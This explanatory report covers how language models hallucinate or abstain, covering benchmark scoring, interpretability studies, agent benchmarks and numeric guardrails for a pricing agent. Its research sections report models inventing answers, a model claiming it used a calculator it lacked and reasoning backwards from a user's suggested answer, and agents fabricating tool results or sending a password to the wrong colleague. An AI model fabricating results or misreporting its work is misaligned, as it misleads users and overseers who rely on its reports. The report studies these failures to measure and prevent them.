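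Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. Its instructions could still favour a hallucination over an admission of uncertainty, because an answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Accuracy can be misleading. On the short factual questions mentioned earlier, which come from a benchmark called SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and o4-mini, another small OpenAI model, answered 20.6% correctly. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, compared with about 21% for GPT-5-mini, which declined most of the questions. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

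Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores and so end up selecting for guessing. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strongly developers respond to these scores. Kang's reinforcement learning experiment provides more direct evidence, since scoring abstention the same as an error was enough to produce guesses.

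### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. A guess is then worth p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 3 points, the threshold t is 3/4. A guess that is 80% likely to be right earns an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. A guess that is 70% likely to be right earns an average of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty (L = 0), so its threshold is zero. Examiners can create the same incentive as a penalty by instead awarding t points for abstaining, which is 0.75 points in the L = 3 example.

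L depends on what happens after an abstention. In the shop described earlier, the best price of $78 earned $784 a week, and a mistaken price of $8 lost $4,116. Suppose these are the only two possible outcomes of a guess. If the shop sells nothing until it has a price, L is 4,116/784 = 5.25, and the agent should be at least 84% sure to guess. But if abstaining means keeping the old price of $80, which earns $780, then compared with that a right guess gains only $4 and a wrong one loses $4,896. L is then 1,224, and the agent should change the price only if it is more than 99.9% sure.

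### Telling the model how it will be scored

A model cannot adjust to a penalty it has not been given, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state in each question how many points an error or an abstention will earn. They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice and checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

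The experiment tested four leading models of early 2026 on SimpleQA. Each cell in the table shows the result without the consistency check, then with it. The shares of right and wrong answers come from questions that did not state the scoring, while the scores come from questions that stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
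| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and more than two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring included a stated penalty, the check raised every model's score.

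Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1 applied in both cases, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question left the penalty out and 0.18 when it was stated. But the models still guessed too much. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The check also improved scores slightly when the rubric stated no penalty, but under a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. With an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The open rubric adds a clear target that can vary with the stakes, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state one. The experiment also does not show that a model developed under open rubrics would hallucinate less in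 ordinary conversation.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its main score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so L is 1 and a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. When the benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

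The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Correct answers are not part of the formula.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In late October, its post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The live results in early December show Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so more reasoning does not always reduce guessing.

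These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the December results with 79% of questions right and a score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly (79 − 12 = 67). Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%. A wrong answer also may not be a guess in the usual sense, because a model can be confidently mistaken about something it has learned.

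How often a model guesses can change a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded, but it trailed other leading models on hallucination. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, introduced in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, so earlier figures are not directly comparable with the latest ones.

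*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was much lower, at first 4.2% and then 2%. Such a rate means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked and what the denominator was.

At least one prominent leaderboard now partly penalises guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's main index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. At high accuracy, this combination can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Take a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions. If it turns one abstention into a right answer, accuracy rises to 80%, but the hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because the 12 wrong answers are now divided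 by 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21. Its contribution to the index falls slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00 points. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's results, at 1%. OpenAI's explainer *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little knowledge has to determine whether it can answer each one. A model that declines may be honest, but it is of little use to someone who needs the answer.

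Gekhman and colleagues measured how many right answers a model loses when it is trained to abstain. Half of their fine-tuning examples were unknown to the model, and they replaced the answers to these with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Right answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. The model lost one right answer for every five errors it avoided. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, this improves the total score when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.2 points. With the consistency check, some models lost more right answers per error avoided. Gemini 3 Pro lost about one for every two, so the check improves its score only if the penalty is more than about half a point.

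These calculations assume no penalty for abstaining, but when a model abstains, someone else often has to find the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and each referral to an employee loses 1. A right answer then scores 2 points more than a referral and a wrong one scores 2 points less, so the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. An agent that kept the 75% threshold would refer many questions that it should have answered.

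## What models and agents do when their knowledge runs out

Researchers have examined and altered models' internal activity to look for the signals that lead a model to answer or abstain. Some of these signals respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model may then invent an answer. If the model is running as an agent, it can act on that invented answer.

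### Recognising a name

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) analysed these activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns, called features, drawn from many thousands. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text on which it is active.

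Researchers asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four types of name. For example, one feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and another on the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

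The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a large multiple of a feature to its activations while it runs. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made a small version of Gemma 2 abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it abstain on a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, when it would otherwise have abstained. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

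The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. Transformers use an operation called attention to copy information between tokens, including facts about a subject from its name to the position where the answer will appear. Steering with the feature weakened attention to the name, even when the model knew the subject.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features also changed how often the chat model abstained. This suggests that fine-tuning a model to abstain builds on a familiarity signal it already learned in pretraining.

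### Declining by default

Anthropic described a fuller mechanism in 2025 in its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers on how language models work internally. Its researchers traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, activate or suppress one another. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but the sentence needed a sport to complete it. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

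The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question, so the model tends to decline. Names activate "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "Basketball". An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, does not activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines.

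To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

A familiar name can switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, these features were inactive, and the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper. A pricing agent might likewise invent a price for a new lamp because the brand is familiar.

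A model may also abstain even when it has the answer. In a later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied "I don't know!", although it answered correctly without that instruction.

### Does the model normally use these features?

Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect in Gemma 2, where steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. But steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value on the name's last token, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value on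 the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only about 12% of the natural difference in abstention, and this effect could be due to chance. A similar test with a signal for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at natural values.

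The familiarity signal seems real, but the single features that Ferrando and colleagues identified account for little of its effect. Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, copying this signal into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names. Removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated.

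Anthropic's experiments are open to the same objection. Its researchers acknowledge that their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and that activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The Karpathy case is therefore good evidence that hallucination can happen this way, but not of how often it does.

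A model can fail to abstain even when it contains a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identified a signal that completely separated fake names from real ones, but the signal made the tokens that begin a refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, the model was leaning towards repeating part of the country's name.

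### Abstention signals that come too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this gap in ten newer open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their questions included some with no definite answer and some that lacked the necessary information. From the scores that a model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply, the researchers calculated

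margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention.

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

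The margin between answering and abstaining is the sum of contributions from the network's parts. Contributions towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Most of the contributions towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the margin. Moderately amplifying the parts that promote abstention cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions it abstained on from 32.0% to 41.5%.

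In Anthropic's account, by contrast, the tendency to decline comes first and recognition suppresses it. The two teams used different models and kinds of question, so both accounts may be right. The late-signal account is also more complex than a contest between two forces. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts they had labelled as promoting answers, the models answered more often, apparently because those parts also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

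Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the type of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects using 15 relations, such as the one between a person and their country. For some relations, a single simple formula approximately converts the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. Models were more likely to invent answers for these relations than for the others, where they were more likely to decline. This may be because the formula yields an answer even for subjects the model doesn't know.

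### Hallucinating, rephrasing and repeating

Models can also run out of facts partway through an answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared hallucination with two cruder fallbacks: repeating earlier text word for word, and producing degenerate text, which keeps a sentence pattern and changes only details. To provoke these fallbacks, they asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five, and left the model to complete it.

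The tests covered open models released up to 2024. In the Pythia family, whose members differ in size but share the same training data, small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. Fine-tuning on instructions and more pretraining also shifted models from repetition toward invention. When the subject was fictitious, none of the models abstained, and about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters were inventions, compared with over 30% from larger ones.

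Within a single long answer, models went through these failures in the reverse order. As they ran out of correct facts, they first hallucinated, then produced degenerate text, and finally repeated the same lines. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition but increased hallucination. This is worse for a shop, because staff will notice an agent that repeats itself but may not notice an invented price.

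Newer models fit this pattern only partly. Nguyen's models leaned towards answering about a quarter of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on the rest. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on names of varying fame. One group often responded that it did not recognise a name, while another always wrote a confident biography. Abstention has become a common alternative to hallucination, though not in every model. The largest Llama 3 model was already an exception to the pattern in 2024, because it often stopped early or changed the subject instead of filling the list. The newer studies did not count repetitions, so they can't confirm the full order of fallbacks.

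### Unfamiliar task structures

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) studied how well chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, works on unfamiliar task structures. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy so they could control exactly how the test questions differed from the training data.

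One paper tested chain-of-thought reasoning on questions that differed from the training data in task, length or format. In a shop, comparable changes might be a new kind of discount, a calculation with five steps instead of three, and prices in a table instead of a sentence. The reasoning worked on questions like those in the training data but broke down on questions that differed from them. The paper calls chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" and concludes that it reproduces patterns from training.

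This is strong evidence about the models in the experiment, but large models may not fail as easily. A model trained only on artificial tasks has nothing else to draw on, whereas a commercial model has been trained on a huge variety of tasks. For example, DeepSeek-R1's training in step-by-step reasoning helped it count letters that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on a commercial model, because they don't know what its training data left out.

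Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some evidence about larger models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore combining two facts, not just reciting a memorised answer, although the question was of a familiar kind.

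The model did worse when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it did not have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though they could have missed some of the computation. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it and wrote intermediate steps that led there. Large models can thus produce convincing steps with no calculation behind them, as the DataAlchemy results would suggest. Experiments on small models cannot show how often large models do this.

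### From invention to action

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, count an agent's action as hallucinated if it rests on an invention or a misreading of the agent's own input. They distinguish three kinds by what the action conflicts with:

- **The task instructions.** The agent might pursue a goal that the user never expressed.
- **The history of the run.** The agent might repeat a step that it has already completed.
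- **The current observations.** The agent might click a button that is not on the screen.

In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it gave a faulty command to open the chat with Mark, so the screen still showed the chat with Mike. The agent carried on as if the command had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. In another case, a colleague asked an agent a question outside its task. The agent replied "1-2 weeks", although nothing in its input supported any estimate.

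Such failures are hard to reproduce, because an agent may take a different path on each run. Zhang and colleagues therefore freeze a run just before the risky step and ask each model for the next action. The frozen moments come from six situations that often cause trouble:

- a question outside the agent's task
- an action that does not have the expected effect
- an impossible goal
- unclear or misleading instructions
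- a history of repeated or failed actions
- a distracting pop-up.

A second language model then judges whether the action fits the context. Even leading models of the time hallucinated actions, and the gap between open and closed models was smaller than the researchers expected. But the benchmark uses deliberately selected risky moments, so its results don't measure how often agents hallucinate in everyday use.

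### Reporting the results of tools that never ran

An agent can also invent a tool's result. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured this in 13 agents. The task set had 674 weather tasks, 667 calendar tasks, 559 medical tasks, 100 general knowledge questions and 300 shopping tasks, and each experiment used a sample of them. The tools were simulated, so a program could work out what most calls should have returned and check the agent's actions and answer against it. The program excluded tasks that it could not verify, such as the knowledge questions, and gave every other run the first outcome that applied:

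| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct | The tools, their inputs, any changes to records and the reported values were all right |
| Fabricated | The agent reported results although no tool ran, or claimed a change that never succeeded |
| Schema error | Every call had an invalid format, and the agent claimed no result |
| Refused | The agent declined the task |
| Incomplete | A required call was missing or out of order |
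| Wrong parameters | A required call ran with a wrong input |
| Wrong state | The agent made the wrong changes to the records |
| Wrong answer values | The calls were right, but the answer misreported the results |

In ordinary runs, the share of correct outcomes ranged from 5.6% for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 77.1% for o3-mini. A cruder scoring method, based on whether an answer contained words from a description of the task, rated 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers as correct. An invented forecast for Mumbai could pass because it mentioned Mumbai.

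Gurram measured fabrication across all 13 agents with a separate rule that counted runs where the agent reported a result without any tool output. The rate was 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, between 6.5% and 18% for eight others, and 0.5% or less for GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. These are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

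Much of the problem lay in the software around the models. Commercial models made no tool call in 469 of these runs, and in 462 of those the model wrote a call and a final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could be used, so the answer contained a result the model had made up. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Developers could prevent many of these fabrications by making the model stop after each call, or by rejecting any answer written before the call has run.

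### How one wrong value spreads

Gurram also tested how a wrong value affects a run by changing one input to the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and comparing the result with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where every call in the altered run had a valid format, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no change, only because they rarely completed a tool call that could be corrupted.

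The experimenter planted a wrong value in the input to the agent's call, which turned 286 correct runs into wrong ones. In 157 of those runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right input. Because the experimenter introduced the error and the agent could not stop the call before it ran, the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often models introduce them.

A pricing agent could make a similar mistake by looking up the wrong product. If it is pricing a lamp that costs the seller $50 but the database correctly returns a cost of $30 for a different lamp, a price of $45 would look profitable but lose money. Checking the format of the call would not catch the mistake, because the other lamp's product number is also valid.

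Gurram tried a simple monitor that abstained after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it abstained on 186 of 475 tasks whose answers a program could check. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught more errors, about 130. The monitor also missed the planted errors, because the temperature in Manchester was a real tool result, even though it was for the wrong city. Comparing the tool's input with the city in the user's request would address this error. In a replay, such a check separated altered runs from unaltered ones, but partly because of how the experiment planted the errors, so Gurram presents it only as an idea for future work.

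## Hard numeric limits on outputs

An agent that has invented a cost, or looked up the wrong one, may then propose any price. A hard numeric limit keeps the final number inside a range, whatever caused the error. Software can apply the limit while the model writes the number or afterward, and the timing affects whether anyone notices the bad proposal.

### Limiting the digits as the model writes them

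Constrained decoding can enforce a price range by blocking digits as the model writes. Suppose the shop accepts only whole-dollar prices from $55, which is 1.1 times the product's cost of $50, to $150. If each digit is one token, the software permits these continuations:

| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 |
| 5 | 5 to 9 |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | Any digit |
| 1 | 0 to 5 |
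| 10 to 14 | Any digit |
| 15 | 0 |
| A complete price from 55 to 150 | Only the end of the number |

*ChopChop* (2025), which presents a framework for constrained decoding, calls such decoding sound if every output satisfies the constraint. If a price is constrained to a range, sound decoding therefore keeps it in that range, but the model can still make the price up.

After blocking some tokens, the software rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 100% again:

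new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of the permitted tokens

Suppose the model favours $200 for the product whose best price is $78. Its probabilities for the first digit might change like this:

| First digit | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 41% |
| 7 | 8% | 28% |
| 8 | 6% | 21% |
| 5, 6 or 9 | 3% | 10% |
| 0, 3 or 4 | 1% | 0% |

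The permitted digits together had only 29% of the probability, so the 1 rises from 12% to 41% (12 ÷ 29). Suppose that after the 1, the model gives 64% to 8 and 9 together, 20% to 5 and 16% to smaller digits. The mask blocks 8 and 9, which raises the 5 to 56% (20 ÷ 36). After 15, only 0 is possible. If the software always picks the most likely permitted token, the price will be $150.

Anyone who saw a price of $200 for a product that last sold at $80 would have suspected a mistake. The mask replaces that price with another invented one within the allowed range, so the error is no longer obvious. The shop gains nothing from the change, because nobody buys this product above $106.

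If the software picks tokens at random, the mask does make the best price more likely. Suppose that, without the mask, half of the prices starting with 7 are $78, half of those starting with 15 are $150 and the rest of those are too high. Suppose also that the other permitted beginnings always lead to a price in the range. The probabilities are then:

| Final price | Without the mask | With the mask |
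|---|---|---|
| $78 | 4% | 14% |
| $150 | 1% | 23% |
| Any other price in the range | 15% | 63% |
| A price outside the range | 80% | 0% |

The chance of the best price has more than tripled, but the chance of a wrong price that looks valid has risen from 16% to 86%.

### How masking distorts the model's preferences

The model in this example is more than three times as likely to write $78 as $150 without the mask, but more likely to write $150 with it. *AdapTrack* (2025) proposes that a constrained model should keep the original ratios between valid outputs. Ordinary masking does not, because it rescales one token at a time without accounting for what it will have to block later. Here, it raised the probability of all three digits in $150 but only the first digit in $78.

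*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion can become large when the permitted tokens have low probability at many steps. This is a problem for guardrails, because a limit matters most when the model assigns high probability to outputs outside it.

A simple way to keep the ratios is to generate whole prices without a mask and discard them until one falls in the range. In the example this would take about five attempts on average, but it becomes very slow when valid outputs are rare. A more sophisticated correction, ASAp, uses earlier samples to identify which beginnings lead to dead ends. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

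Masking also doesn't account for numerical distance. If the model's most likely price is $48, slightly below the minimum, the mask blocks the 4. The next most likely first digit may well be 1, so the price can become $150.

### Do constraints make models less accurate?

Masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if that answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this with one line of algebra:

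P(correct, with mask) = P(correct, without mask) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

Each Z is the share of probability on permitted tokens at one step of writing the correct answer. No share exceeds 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability. For $78, the first share is 0.29 and the others are 1, which gives 4% ÷ 0.29, or 14%.

The researchers also tested constraints on ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest gain from restricting the answer itself was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B on the task of joining the last letters of four names, where the answer had to be exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the constraint, it answered "oyaa". On school maths problems, restricting the answer helped mainly by standardising its format, such as turning 28.00 into 28.

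In these cases the model had already worked out the answer. A mask cannot supply a fact the model lacks, and it lowers accuracy if it excludes the answer the model would naturally give. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews but blocked the words "Positive" and "Negative", leaving only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad".

Other researchers have found that structured output makes models worse at reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, asking for a format such as JSON, a standard layout of named fields, lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcement accounted for only 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when they were only asked for a format. When software enforced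 the format, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths with XML but improved slightly with JSON.

Constrained decoding can also slow models down. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that, on school maths problems, small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding as with a plain prompt, and produced fewer correct and usable answers than with an optimised prompt. However, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

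These results conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem assumes that the reasoning is fixed, whereas a format that covers the whole reply can change the reasoning. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely and then format the answer. A pricing agent should therefore reason without constraints and have only its final number restricted. Both teams measured accuracy, but not how many of the remaining errors became harder to spot.

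### Support for numeric ranges

Developers usually set a range in a schema, a description of the fields an answer must contain. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a temperature that must lie between −130 and 130, but OpenAI does not support minimum and maximum values for fine-tuned models. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced in November 2025 that its interface for Gemini models now supported minimum and maximum values. Google Cloud's *Structured output* advises developers to use fewer such limits if a valid schema produces an error. For open models, llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* gives the example of an age from 0 to 150.

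Anthropic's constrained decoding does not support numeric ranges. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request containing a minimum or maximum will return an error. Most of the company's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description. Anthropic says some also check the finished response against the original limit. The description is only a prompt, so the check is the only hard constraint. A developer could also list all 96 whole-dollar prices from $55 to $150 as permitted values, which Anthropic's system does enforce.

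Some systems may drop a limit without warning. dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, last verified in February 2026, lists Gemini as silently ignoring features it does not support, including limits of the form "more than 50". A developer who wrote "more than 50" instead of "at least 51" would get no limit and no error message. dottxt sells a competing product, but its claim is easy to test.

Even when a numeric limit is supported, a reply may break the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit. The software that receives the reply should therefore check it again.

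A schema can also force a model to guess. OpenAI requires the model to fill every field, so the model cannot abstain when a price field accepts only numbers from 55 to 150. Developers can also permit "null", meaning no value, so that the model can abstain, but it may still output a price.

### Checking the finished number

A check after generation can see the original $200. The software then has several options.

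The software can reject the price, tell the model why and ask again. This works well if the model misread a field or made an arithmetic error. If the model lacks the information, it may pick a number that passes. That price is still invented, although the log will contain the rejected one. The software also needs a maximum number of attempts and a fallback for when they run out.

Repair replaces a forbidden output with a permitted one. For a single number x with lower limit L and upper limit U, the usual repair is clipping:

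clip(x) = min(max(x, L), U)

With limits of $55 and $150, clipping turns $200 into $150 and $48 into $55, and leaves $60 alone.

If a rule covers several numbers together, clipping each one separately may not satisfy it. Suppose a discount and a coupon may together take at most 30 percentage points off a price, and the agent proposes 25 and 15. Clipping each at 30 changes neither, and their sum is still 40. Projection replaces them with the nearest permitted combination, 20 and 10. For one number in one range, projection and clipping are the same. "Nearest" depends on the units, so if a repair involves both dollars and percentages, the designer has to decide how many dollars count as much as one percentage point.

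A rate limit restricts how far a number can move from its previous value. It slows a series of bad decisions, which gives staff time to notice, but it does not stop them. If a price may rise by 50% a week, $80 can become $120 after one week and $180 after two.

The software can also fall back on a safe action, such as keeping the old price or asking an employee. In the shop, keeping the price at $80 earns $780 a week, while a repaired price of $150 earns nothing. A proposal far outside the range suggests that something is wrong with the model's information, so it makes little sense to use the closest permitted price. A new product may have no old price, and then the software has to ask someone.

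Whichever option developers choose, they should keep a record of the model's original proposal. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives an example from content moderation, in which a model classes a message as safe but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The final record includes the rule's decision and the model's verdict and reasoning, and Temporal suggests sending every override to an audit log.

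### Chimera's rules and the $200 price

Akarlar combined several of these repairs in Chimera, a pricing system. A component called the Guardian enforces these limits:

- a price of at least 1.1 times the cost
- a profit margin of at least 15%
- a price of at most $150
- a weekly price change between −40% and +50%
- weekly advertising spending of at most $5,000, rising by no more than $1,000 a week.

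With a cost of $50, the first rule gives a floor of $55. The margin rule is stricter. If margin means profit as a share of the price, the margin rule's floor is $50 ÷ 0.85, or about $59.

The repair code first clips the percentage change, then applies the $150 cap, and finally raises the price to the floor if necessary. For example, a proposal of $200 is 150% above the last price of $80, so the Guardian cuts the rise to 50%, which gives $120. This is below the cap and above the floor, so it becomes the new price. But it is $42 above the best price of $78, and the shop sells nothing.

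| Proposed price | Price after repair | Weekly profit without repair | Weekly profit with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | $60 | $460 | $460 |
| $45 | $59 | −$305 | $423 |
| $8 | $59 | −$4,116 | $423 |

The rules work well against prices below the floor, but they leave the $60 price alone.

### Chimera in simulation

Akarlar compared three designs, all using GPT-4o. In the first, the model set prices and advertising with no checks. The second added the Guardian. The third was the full Chimera system, which also had a causal engine, a learned model that predicts how an action will change profit and customers' trust. Each week, Chimera's language model proposed three plans, checked them against the rules, got predictions and chose one.

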